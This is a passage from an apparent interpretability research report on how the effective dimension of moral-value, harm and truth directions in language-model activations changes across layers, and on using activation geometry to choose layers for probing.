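List length fully explains why the 1,036 concepts have a higher participation ratio than the six foundations. The concepts overlap slightly more than the foundations do, so six of them drawn at random would have a ratio of about 4, a little below that of the foundations. The ratio for the whole list is almost at its ceiling of 10.4. Length can't explain the harm result, because it works in the opposite direction. A random set of 55 concepts would have a ratio of about 9.

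Centring has a very large effect on the harm set and a small one on the foundations. If the 5% of the harm spectrum outside the leading component is evenly spread noise, subtracting the mean direction would remove the shared axis and leave 54 nearly equal eigenvalues. The 95% count would then rise from 1 to 52, so the foundations study's conventions could have given nearly the maximum dimension for the same 55 vectors. Shah and colleagues' uncentred 95% count still gives 6 for the foundations at all three layers with published matrices. The stable rank, the formula most favorable to a low figure, gives about 2.6, so neither measure reduces the foundations to one dimension.

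The foundations and the harm categories thus differ in the vectors themselves, whose typical cosines are about 0.27 and 0.95 respectively. Some of this gap is noise, because each foundation has only 32 training pairs. Our rough correction for this noise would raise the foundations' typical cosine at layer 7 to about 0.5.

The shared safe prompts probably account for more. Sharing the neutral texts raised the mean cosine of Reblitz-Richardson's unrelated concepts from 0.013 to 0.53. With that much overlap, 55 directions have a participation ratio of at most 3.4 even if the concepts are unrelated. Something else must lower the ratio from 3.4 to 1.1. Kinds of harm may resemble each other more than grammaticality and sentiment do, but the similarity would have to be unusually strong, since no family among the 1,036 concepts has a mean cosine above 0.76. The small number of safe prompts, the shared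 question format of the harmful prompts and the identical starting weights could each add to the overlap.

An experiment on the same model and 55 categories could separate these explanations. It would give each category its own harmless questions, matched in topic and wording to the harmful ones, start each probe from different random weights, and report the uncentred participation ratio. If the ratio stayed near 1, that would be good evidence for a single harm axis. A rise to 4 or more would mean that most of the published result came from the ten safe prompts and the training procedure.

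## Why the effective dimension changes from layer to layer

In the study of six moral foundations, the limits on the participation ratio change by only about half a dimension across layers, which could be due to noise. Larger changes are possible, but some would have nothing to do with values. A layer can make value directions more alike by adding the same vector to all of them, even if the model still tells the values apart equally well. Directions can also look more alike at one layer because the estimates there are less noisy.

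### A common component and separate parts

The model that described the effect of shared contrast texts can also describe changes with depth. At layer $\ell$, the difference in means for value $i$ is $v_{i,\ell} = b_\ell + u_{i,\ell}$, where $b_\ell$ is common to all the values and $u_{i,\ell}$ is specific to value $i$. If the specific parts have equal lengths and are perpendicular to one another and to $b_\ell$, the cosine between any two value directions equals the common share, $\|b_\ell\|^2 / \|v_{i,\ell}\|^2$.

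The table gives our calculations for 20 directions at three layers where only the common component grows.

| Length of common component | Length of each own part | Common share | Participation ratio, uncentred | Participation ratio, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 16.8 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 19 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 19 |

The uncentred ratio falls by a factor of 11, although the part of each direction that is not shared with the others stays the same. Subtracting the mean direction removes the shared component and leaves 19 equal dimensions in every row.

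The uncentred ratio can also stay almost flat while the centred ratio changes sharply. Suppose that at one layer, 20 directions have a common share of 0.7, and their own parts are perpendicular to one another. At a later layer, the common share is only 0.05, and the own parts lie evenly around a circle. We calculate that the uncentred ratio rises only from 1.9 to 2.2, while the centred ratio falls from 19 to 2. A plot of the uncentred ratio shows how many separate readings a set of monitors would give at each layer, but it can miss a large change in how the values differ from one another that the centred ratio would show.

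Research on truth supports the idea of a common component plus separate parts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa, but training on all domains together gives a direction that works across them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* fits a separate truth axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer, in 14 models. We calculate from its published eigenvalue gaps that the largest eigenvalue of the cosine matrix is 2.7 to 12 times the next one, depending on the model. These figures describe one layer per model, so they don't show whether the common component grows with depth.

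The assumption of perpendicular own parts is less realistic, so a common component near zero doesn't guarantee a high effective dimension. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracts vectors for 500 concept words at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B and subtracts the mean activation for 100 unrelated words. The mean cosine between the resulting vectors is only 0.032, so almost no common component remains. We calculate that perpendicular own parts would give a participation ratio of about 330, but the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.281, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

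### How a layer changes the balance

Because each module adds its output to the residual stream, the difference in means also changes by addition:

$$v_{i,\ell} = v_{i,\ell-1} + \Delta a_{i,\ell} + \Delta m_{i,\ell},$$

where $\Delta a_{i,\ell}$ and $\Delta m_{i,\ell}$ are the differences between the mean attention and feed-forward outputs for the value texts and the contrast texts. Any change in the cosines of these directions between two layers must come from the two added terms. If the terms are similar for all values, the common component grows. The equation does not apply to probe weights, which also depend on how the activations vary.

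The clearest evidence that overlap can change with depth comes from Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used nine methods to extract risk-taking directions from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods used instructions for a particular gambling task, two used the model's own choices in such tasks, and five used descriptions of a risk-taking person or a personality profile.

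Directions built from descriptions became more alike with depth. Their absolute cosine rose at a rate of 0.74 over the full depth of a model, or about 0.25 over a third of it. For five directions, raising every cosine from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the participation ratio from 4.0 to 2.5. The only pair of instruction-based directions converged at a similar rate. The increase levelled off in later layers.

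Cosines between the three groups hardly changed, so the growing overlap did not come from a component common to all nine directions. Instead, the directions within each group became more similar, which would lower both the centred and uncentred ratios. Depth also mattered much less than the extraction method. In a regression on all 36 pairs, the groups that a pair came from explained 60% of the variation in overlap, and depth explained another 4.5%. All nine directions are attempts to find one disposition, but directions for different values could behave the same way, with related values converging while unrelated ones stay apart.

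### Directions can rotate while the dimension stays the same

A value's direction at one layer may have little in common with its direction a few layers later. This has no necessary effect on the dimension of the set. If one rotation $R$ takes every direction from layer $\ell$ to the next, then $V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell R$ and

$$G_{\ell+1} = V_\ell R R^\top V_\ell^\top = V_\ell V_\ell^\top = G_\ell,$$

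because a rotation satisfies $RR^\top = I$. All the cosines within the layer stay the same, and so does every measure based on them. The coordinate system has no fixed meaning in any case. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites earlier work showing that one can rotate the entire residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the model computes exactly the same function.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured rotation for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, in 29 models. He divided each model's depth into segments around the layers where a concept separates best, and compared the difference in means at the start and end of each segment. The mean absolute cosine between the two was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given about 0.970. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model.

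Because the segments differ in length, 0.285 is not a rate per layer. The mean cosine between the directions at the last layer of a segment and at the next layer was 0.828. If every step turned the direction this much, independently of earlier steps, about seven steps would bring the cosine down to 0.27. Henry estimates each layer's direction separately and does not follow one vector across layers, so "rotation" here means that the estimates differ.

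Kocielnik and colleagues found faster rotation. In all four models, a risk direction had a cosine of about 0.5 with itself two layers away and was close to chance level eight layers away. The grouping of the nine directions was still visible at every depth. The exception to the fast rotation was a direction averaged over the model's own answers, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. Most of the other directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its next word, so some of the rotation may come from that token position rather than from the disposition.

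Later layers also enlarge differences that arose earlier, which helps to explain why early directions don't persist. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) disturbed the activations of Pythia-410M at layers 8 to 15. The displacement had more than tripled by layer 23 with no further interference. They found different patterns in models with another form of normalisation, so this growth factor may not apply to those models.

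Some directions stay partly aligned across layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for different cues in a prompt, each taken from a different layer of Gemma-3 12B. Three of the vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they came from layers between 12 and 41. A vector from layer 3, for the same kind of cue on another dataset, aligned with none of its counterparts from other layers. The high cosines may reflect a stable representation, or a few coordinates that are large at every layer.

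A direction can also steer a model at layers where the model represents the concept with a different direction. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many separate features. In Gemma-2-9B, the closest matches to a layer-28 feature were generally less similar to it at layers farther from layer 28. Adding the layer-28 feature's vector at earlier layers still steered the model about as strongly, because the residual stream carried the vector forward. Successful steering with one vector at many layers is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concept the same way at all of them.

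Because a concept's direction rotates from layer to layer, researchers should compute cosines within each layer before averaging over layers. Kocielnik and colleagues found that averaging the vectors over layers first changed the cosines roughly eightfold. Stacking directions from several layers in one matrix would also give a misleading effective dimension. If the cosine between a concept's directions at two layers halves for every two layers between them, nine directions taken two layers apart have a participation ratio of 5.7 by our calculation, although all nine represent the same concept.

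### The "value axis" in Qwen3-8B

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, June 2026) found an abrupt turn in a direction called the value axis. "Value" here has its reinforcement learning meaning, the expected success of the model's current approach, and does not refer to a moral value or one of Schwartz's values.

To find the axis, the researchers generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. After some attempts, the assistant discovers the rule. The researchers took the first paragraph after that discovery and averaged Qwen3-8B's activations over the tokens after the point where the text satisfies the rule, then subtracted the average over the tokens before it. At layers 21 and 22, the resulting direction separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25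 rules they had not used to construct it.

In the 36-layer model, the directions before layer 13 were nearly orthogonal to those after it, while the directions in the middle and late layers were very similar to one another. Jiang and colleagues infer that the representation of expected success emerges in the middle of the network. Their steering results support this interpretation for the later direction. At layer 21, pushing activations towards high value made the model less likely to reconsider its approach to mathematics problems, and pushing them towards low value made it more likely to.

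What the early direction represents is less clear. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph than the "before" tokens, so part of the difference may reflect position. The turn at layer 13 could then mark a change from representing position or wording to representing expected success. The result also concerns a single direction, whereas effective dimension describes a set of directions. If ten moral value directions turned together at layer 13, their participation ratio would not change.

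### Word-level features in early layers

Early layers have combined little information across words, so directions extracted there should depend heavily on vocabulary. At the embedding layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, so with average pooling, a difference in means is the difference between two average token vectors. Vocabulary can raise the effective dimension by making the directions differ, for example if care texts mention hospitals and loyalty texts mention teams. It can also lower the effective dimension by giving the directions a shared component, for example if all the value texts use emotional words that the contrast texts lack.

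Information about wording also remains available after the earliest layers. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the activations of Llama-2-7b. The nearest word was correct in 47% of cases with the raw activations, and in 80% after a transformation built from attention heads that copy word meanings. A transformation built from heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Form and meaning thus occupy different subspaces of the same activation. A difference in means uses the whole activation, so differences in wording between the two sets of texts can affect it well beyond the first layers.

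With last-token pooling, the figures for early layers depend on what the last token is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* ends every sentence with a full stop, so that the true and false sentences in a pair finish with the same token. When the full stop was removed, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the average gap in AUROC between a full probe and the single truth axis fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth looked almost perfectly one-dimensional in that case because of word identity.

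The full stop creates a different problem at the embedding layer, where all 528 cosines between the 33 truth axes are exactly 1. The study concludes that the model's layers build the differences between these axes. We agree, but the cosines contain no information, because before any attention every sentence has the same vector at its final full stop. Each true–false difference is therefore zero, and no axis exists. The software presumably returned the same default vector 33 times. A plot over depth would show a participation ratio of 1 at that layer and a sharp rise afterwards, even though the first point measures nothing.

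### Abstraction in middle layers

If middle layers represent meaning more than wording, the directions for similar values described in different words could move closer together there, lowering the effective dimension. The directions for values that share vocabulary but differ in meaning could also move apart, raising it.

The 33 truth axes have a reproducible arrangement in the middle layers but not near the input. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* repeated the extraction on four samples of facts for each model and correlated the cosine matrices. The correlations averaged between −0.04 and 0.12 at an early layer, depending on the model, and between 0.59 and 0.87 at the layer where truth was most readable. The arrangement is also similar in different models. These results don't show whether the effective dimension rises or falls with depth, because a correlation between cosine matrices ignores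 their average level. The early axes could all be nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular and still give a correlation near zero.

### Truth directions and the model's knowledge

Effective dimension may also depend on how well the model has learned the material. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, published in July 2026, argues that a model represents truth along a single axis for facts it has learned, and along more directions as its knowledge decreases.

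For familiar facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attempts to find further useful dimensions failed. The AUROC was 0.938 with the axis alone and 0.931 with a second direction added. On harder facts, combining readings from all layers improved on the best layer by less than 0.02. These results concern reading truth rather than controlling it. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) reports multi-dimensional cones that influence truth-related behavior in several model families, so directions that add nothing to a classifier may still affect what a model does.

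The evidence that truth spreads over more dimensions for less familiar facts is weaker. The study uses the gap between the probe and the single axis as an indicator of this spread.

| Material | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, where the model reproduces 32% of the facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| A mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

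The gap widens by only 0.011 between common and obscure facts. This could easily be noise, since the sampling error of a single AUROC in the study is about 0.022. The gap widens much more for the mixture, which suggests that different kinds of statement need different directions. But a linear probe uses only one direction, so its better score on the mixture could come from a more suitable single direction.

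The comparison between models is also inconclusive. The study states that the gap shrinks as knowledge increases within each model family, but its figures contradict this in three families. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B, knowledge rises from 28% to 32% and the gap widens from 0.057 to 0.062. The gap also widens slightly with knowledge in the two Granite models. In Gemma-2-2b, knowledge is slightly lower in the chat version than in the base version, but the gap is far smaller, at 0.007 against 0.098. Across all 14 models, we calculate a correlation of only −0.08 between knowledge and the gap.

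Noise could also explain the apparent spread. When a model hasn't learned a set of facts, its activations may differ little between true and false statements, and the estimated axis is then mostly error. In OLMo-2 1B, only 13 of the 33 kinds of fact had an AUROC above 0.6. Restricting the analysis to kinds of fact above that threshold raised the repeatability of the cosine matrix from 0.59 to 0.91. The directions for values that a model represents poorly could be noisy in the same way, which would make them look unusually independent.

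### Attention, feed-forward modules and the next token

The same study measures how attention and feed-forward modules each contribute to the truth direction. It fits the truth axis to the residual stream just before a feed-forward module adds its output, then projects each module's output onto that axis. At the layer where truth was most readable in Llama-3.2-3B, attention's output separated true from false statements by 1.63 standard deviations in the direction of the axis, while the feed-forward output separated them by 1.43 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The pattern held in the study's standard dense models but not in one mixture-of-experts model.

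When the study fitted the axis after the feed-forward module had added its output, that module appeared to support the axis at its own layer in most models. This was because the fit included the module's output, which biased the axis towards it.

Setting the feed-forward outputs to zero in the three layers after the peak raised the AUROC at the end of those layers by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models tested, while removing attention lowered it in eight. Removing only the part of the feed-forward output that lay along the truth axis recovered an average of 0.014 per layer, too little to account for most of the decline. Removing the rest of the output at the layer after the peak lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in three models and left it unchanged or slightly higher in three others, so later layers seem to use some of what feed-forward modules write in other directions. In the study's interpretation,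 attention carries an existing truth direction forward, while feed-forward modules overwrite it and supply material for the directions at later layers. No one has measured whether the added material is similar across values, which would determine its effect on the participation ratio.

The study suggests that late layers stop representing the fact and prepare the next token. This would increase the component that value directions share if texts about different values lead to similar next words, or the parts specific to each direction if they lead to different ones. The value axis provides limited evidence that concept directions become linked to output words. At layer 21, the tokens it promotes most include Chinese expressions for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but others are fragments of names.

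However, late layers can prepare the next token without erasing a concept. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model that learns a truth direction because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so encoding truth helps it predict text. A value direction might remain in late layers for the same reason. Measuring the angle between each value direction and the model's output directions, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* does for other concepts, would help test how much late layers convert value representations into word predictions.

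### Large coordinates and uneven noise

A few very large coordinates can change the cosines even when the model represents values in the same way. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them rogue dimensions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between two tokens at the start of a text was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The rogue dimensions responded especially to the first position and to full stops.

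A difference in means cancels a large coordinate if its average is the same in both groups of texts, but not if the averages differ, for example because the value texts contain more full stops than the contrast texts. Suppose that at one layer this difference adds the same large coordinate to 20 perpendicular directions, and that it is as large as the length of the rest of each direction. Their participation ratio drops from 20 to 3.5, then recovers if a later layer shrinks the coordinate. Centring removes this effect only if the difference has the same sign for every value. If it is positive for ten values and negative for the other ten, the centred ratio is still only 3.3 (our own calculations).

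Noise can also differ by layer, since the same texts may separate clearly at one depth and barely at another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that researchers can compute cheaply at every layer, the mean cosine $c$ between the difference for each individual pair and the average of all the differences. If the pairs' errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, we calculate that with $n$ pairs the reliability of the average direction is about

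$$r \approx \frac{n c^2 - 1}{(n-1)\,c^2}.$$

With 32 pairs, a $c$ of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.52, and a $c$ of 0.5 gives 0.90. If twenty directions had true pairwise cosines of 0.5 at two layers with these reliabilities, their observed participation ratios would be 8.8 and 4.1. The uncorrected dimension would fall by about half, although only the noise had changed. Even with 32 pairs of pure noise, $c$ would be about 0.18, because each pair contributes to the average it is compared with.

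### A test for a real change

To test whether the dimension really changes between two layers, researchers should use the same texts, tokens, surrounding context and extraction method at both. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context changes the direction and length of truth vectors, and that relevant context generally changes them more than irrelevant context does. Researchers should also standardise the coordinates separately at each layer and leave out any layer where the pooled tokens are identical in both groups.

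Next, the researchers should equalise the split-half agreement across the two layers for each value. Suppose directions from separate samples of 128 pairs have an agreement of 0.60 at layer 4 and 0.95 at layer 16. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 10 pairs would give an agreement of 0.60 at layer 16. The researchers can draw many random subsets of that size, compute the participation ratio for each, and compare the average with the ratio from the full samples at layer 4. This makes the two layers comparable but leaves both ratios too high. Cosines taken across separate halves of the full data would give a better estimate of the dimension, and both methods should show the same rise or fall between the layers.

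The third requirement is a control set at each layer. It should contain the same number of concepts, all non-moral but some emotional, with similar reliability and texts written in the same way. The two sets should be compared using root-mean-square cosines, because the participation ratio responds unevenly to overlap. If the cosines rise by the same amount in both sets, the cause is probably a general property of the layer, such as a large coordinate or preparation of the next token.

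Two layers tested on the same texts have related errors, so researchers should resample the texts and recompute the difference between the layers each time, instead of comparing separate error bars. Searching many layers for the best result inflates that result, so researchers should also choose the layers in advance or repeat the whole search on shuffled labels. When *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* shuffled its true and false labels, the best layer still had a mean AUROC of 0.588, instead of the 0.5 expected by chance.

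If the overlap rises for the values but not for the controls, the centred ratio helps to identify what changed. A stable ratio would suggest that a component shared by all the values has grown while their differences have remained. If the ratio falls, that would mean the model distinguishes the values along fewer dimensions at the later layer.

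## The dimension of the activations themselves as a guide to the layer

Researchers can measure the dimension of a model's activations using ordinary text, whereas comparing value directions across layers requires enough labelled texts for every value to keep the noise down. At each layer, the activations for thousands of passages form a cloud of points whose dimension changes with depth. If those changes showed which layers are most useful, a researcher could choose one for probing before labelling anything.

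### Estimating the dimension of a cloud

Activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions may lie close to a curved surface with only ten or twenty. The dimension of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension, and the standard way to estimate it is the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues published in 2017. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025) describes the calculation. For each point, the method takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$.

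The ratio depends on the dimension because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball in $d$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^d$. If the density around a point is even, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that extends to the second nearest. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/x$ of the point is then $x^{-d}$, so

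$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

By this formula, the median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

To estimate $d$, the researcher sorts the ratios and writes $F(\mu)$ for the share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$. Solving the equation for the dimension gives

$$d = -\frac{\ln\big(1 - F(\mu)\big)}{\ln \mu}.$$

The points on a plot of $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln\mu$ should therefore fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. Multiplying every activation by a constant leaves the ratios unchanged. The density of activations can also vary across the cloud, as long as it is roughly even around each one.

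TwoNN is sensitive to noise, which spreads points in every direction over short distances and may hide the surface if the two nearest neighbours are too close. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a generalisation called GRIDE, which compares the distances to neighbours number $k$ and $2k$. The paper increases $k$ until the estimate levels off, typically at around 32. The choice of estimator also matters. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) compares four estimators on embeddings from three models. All four correlated with one another above 0.45, but TwoNN deviated most from the rest.

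### Curved clouds and the participation ratio

The participation ratio of the activations' covariance matrix counts perpendicular axes instead, and for a curved cloud it can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Consider the points

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 10t,\ \sin 10t),$$

with $t$ spread evenly from 0 to $2\pi$. A single number, $t$, locates each point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the 20 coordinates have equal variances and no correlation with one another, which makes the participation ratio 20.

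The participation ratio can also be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. If a cloud has 20 independent, normally distributed coordinates and one has ten times the standard deviation of the others, its participation ratio is only 1.4, although its intrinsic dimension is 20. Real models such as Qwen2.5-7B have large coordinates like this. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) reduce their influence by scaling each token's vector to unit length before computing the ratio.

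Published intrinsic dimensions are far below the width of the residual stream. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096. Pedashenko and colleagues find a local dimension of about 10 for the tokens within a single text, and suggest that the same tokens have a linear dimension of about 60. They infer the 60 indirectly, from the number of principal components whose explained variance correlates best with the local dimension, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough sign of how strongly the cloud of token activations curves.

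### A high-dimensional phase

Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension at every layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They recorded the last token's activation for 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile (a mixture of web text, books and code).

In four of the models, a phase of high intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model had another peak near the last layer, which was lower than the main one except in OLMo. Untrained models had no peak, and passages with shuffled words gave a low dimension throughout, so the peak depends on a trained model processing coherent text.

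To find out what changes during this phase, Cheng and colleagues trained small neural-network probes on standard linguistic tests. From about the start of the phase, the probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length. They also became worse at detecting which words it contained, although this ability partly returned in later layers. Accuracy generally peaked or nearly peaked within the phase on three other tests, which required detecting swapped neighbouring words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a random word in place of the original. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their final accuracy within the phase.

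The best evidence that the peak in dimension and the gains in accuracy are linked comes from OPT, where both came late. If the gains occurred at a fixed depth in every model, they would have preceded OPT's peak. Accuracy on most tasks stayed high after the high-dimensional phase ended, so the phase suggests a minimum depth for probing but does not identify the best layer beyond it.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average surprisal, a measure of prediction error, was 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). This is weaker evidence than the $p$-value suggests, because the 15 data points come from only five models, each measured on three collections of text.

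Haim and McNamee later found that the curve depends on which token is used. They computed the participation ratio in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages for each condition. At the full stop that ended every passage, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then stabilised. At the fourth token from the end, which differs between passages, the curve was broader and often had several peaks. A researcher who averages over all tokens therefore can't assume that a curve from last tokens applies.

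The choice of token may also help explain a disagreement about where meaning emerges. Cheng and colleagues associate the emergence of meaning with the expansion of the cloud of activations, whereas an earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues placed it in the contraction that follows. The earlier study averaged over tokens and classified texts by their nearest neighbours, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that these differences in method may be part of the reason.

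### Better scores from middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer by using its activations as text embeddings in 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which reads text in both directions; and Mamba, which has no attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer scored higher than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

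Searching many layers inflates the best score, which could account for much of a 2% improvement, but hardly for 16%.

Skean and colleagues looked for properties of the activations that track these scores. Their main measure is the matrix-based entropy of the activations, which is the logarithm of their entropy-based rank. "Prompt entropy" measures how widely the tokens of one text spread, and "dataset entropy" does the same for the average activations of many texts. Other measures, such as DiME, InfoNCE and LiDAR, test how reliably two copies of a text with random typing errors match each other and not other texts.

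In Pythia, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, and more so in larger models. Cheng and colleagues found a peak of intrinsic dimension in the same model family. The two results are compatible because prompt entropy describes the linear spread of tokens within a text, while intrinsic dimension describes the local arrangement of last tokens from many texts. But the layer with the highest dimension could be in opposite parts of the model depending on the measure.

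Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all of Skean and colleagues' measures were strongly related to task performance, with curvature (how sharply the path from token to token turns), DiME and InfoNCE among the strongest. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy were the most strongly related to performance. Choosing a layer by DiME, without task labels, raised Pythia-410M's average benchmark score by 3%. Selection without labels can therefore work in one small model, but DiME may not be the right measure for another model, and checking that would require labels.

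### Can such a measure choose a layer without labels?

Choosing a layer by the dimension of its activations would take one pass over unlabelled text instead of a labelled test at every layer. Labels for values are expensive, and small labelled sets give noisy comparisons between layers. A measure computed on thousands of ordinary passages would have less sampling noise and could not overfit to a particular list of values.

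However, a measure that correlates highly with performance is useful for choosing a layer only if it also peaks near the layer where performance is highest. Suppose that accuracy rises steadily from layer 1 to layer 20 of a 32-layer model, then falls at half that rate. We calculate that a measure that rises steadily through all 32 layers has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, but its maximum is at layer 32, where accuracy has fallen back to its level at layer 14.

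*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that select a layer without labels, and uses a trained probe to evaluate each choice. Its main comparison covers 383 combinations of model, task and other settings, all with small encoder models, most of which read text in both directions. The table gives each rule's average gain over the last layer, in percentage points, and how often the chosen layer was among the three best.

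| Selection rule | Gain over last layer | Among the three best |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 52% |
| Highest entropy-based rank | 0.45 | 43% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 39% |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 40% |
| Highest participation ratio | −0.71 | 41% |
| Highest stable rank | −0.73 | 40% |
| Best layer, found with labels | 3.00 | 100% |

On average, the participation ratio chose worse layers than always taking the last one. No single measure, intrinsic dimension included, was among the three best more than 43% of the time. Batra and colleagues' Stable Geometry Index combines the entropy-based rank, intrinsic dimension and two other properties of the spectrum with a preference for layers about 80% of the way through the model. It recovers 40% of the possible gain. The index has no fitted coefficients, but labels influenced it indirectly, because its preferred depth comes from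 earlier probing studies.

Probing at a fixed depth may work as well as using geometry to choose a layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. For language models, they propose always probing at 60% depth, using the output of the normalisation step just before the feed-forward module, which recovers 86% of the gain from the best combination of layer and module. This figure is not comparable with the 40% above, because the models, tasks and candidate locations differ. They based the rule on their own survey of locations, so it may work less well on new models. Even so, a geometric measure should have to beat both a fixed depth and the last layer.

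Studies disagree on whether high or low dimension is a good sign. Cheng and colleagues found a weak association between a high peak and better prediction, while most of the measures that Skean and colleagues tested in Pythia-410M fall as performance rises. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* finds lower last-layer dimensions in better Llama models and calls the measure a weak proxy for generalisation. Janapati and Ji found that, as Llama models were fine-tuned, validation accuracy sometimes rose sharply while the intrinsic dimension fell. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) hypothesises that good intermediate layers hold rich and diverse information and also compress what is redundant, which suggest high and low dimension respectively.

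Some of these results compare models or stages of training rather than layers. *IdEst* (2026) also uses intrinsic dimension to choose, without labels, the training settings for self-supervised models. A measure that ranks models well could still fail to rank the layers of one model, where each layer builds on the output of the one before.

A more basic objection is that a general measure doesn't depend on which concept the probe is for, so on a given set of texts it gives the same layer for care, loyalty and sentence length. Cheng and colleagues' probes show that one layer can't suit every concept, because sentence length is easiest to read in the early layers and word order in the high-dimensional phase.

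Forming the cloud from the value texts would only partly help, because the measure would still not depend on the labels and these collections are usually small. Janapati and Ji used 5,000 examples to keep TwoNN stable, whereas the study of six moral foundations had 384 training texts in total. The measure also varies with the type of writing. Pedashenko and colleagues found average dimensions of about 8 for scientific prose and 10.5 for creative and opinion writing, so a change in the measure could reflect how the stories are written.

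We would therefore use the dimension of the activations only to narrow the search. It can be a reason to skip the layers before the high-dimensional phase, but we would need labels to choose among the rest.

### Why value directions can follow a different curve

The dimension of the activations can peak at a different layer from the dimension of a set of value directions. This is because most of the variation in activations comes from topic, wording and syntax, which largely average out when each value direction is computed as a difference in means.

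Suppose that a cloud of activations varies along 40 perpendicular axes with a variance of 1 each. Ten values are present or absent independently, each in half of the texts, and each moves the activation by 0.4 when present. If each value has its own extra axis, the participation ratio is 10 for the value directions and 40.8 for the cloud. If all ten values move the activation along a single extra axis, the ratio for the directions falls to 1, but the ratio for the cloud only falls to 40.6. Doubling the number of background axes roughly doubles the cloud's ratio and leaves the directions' ratio unchanged.

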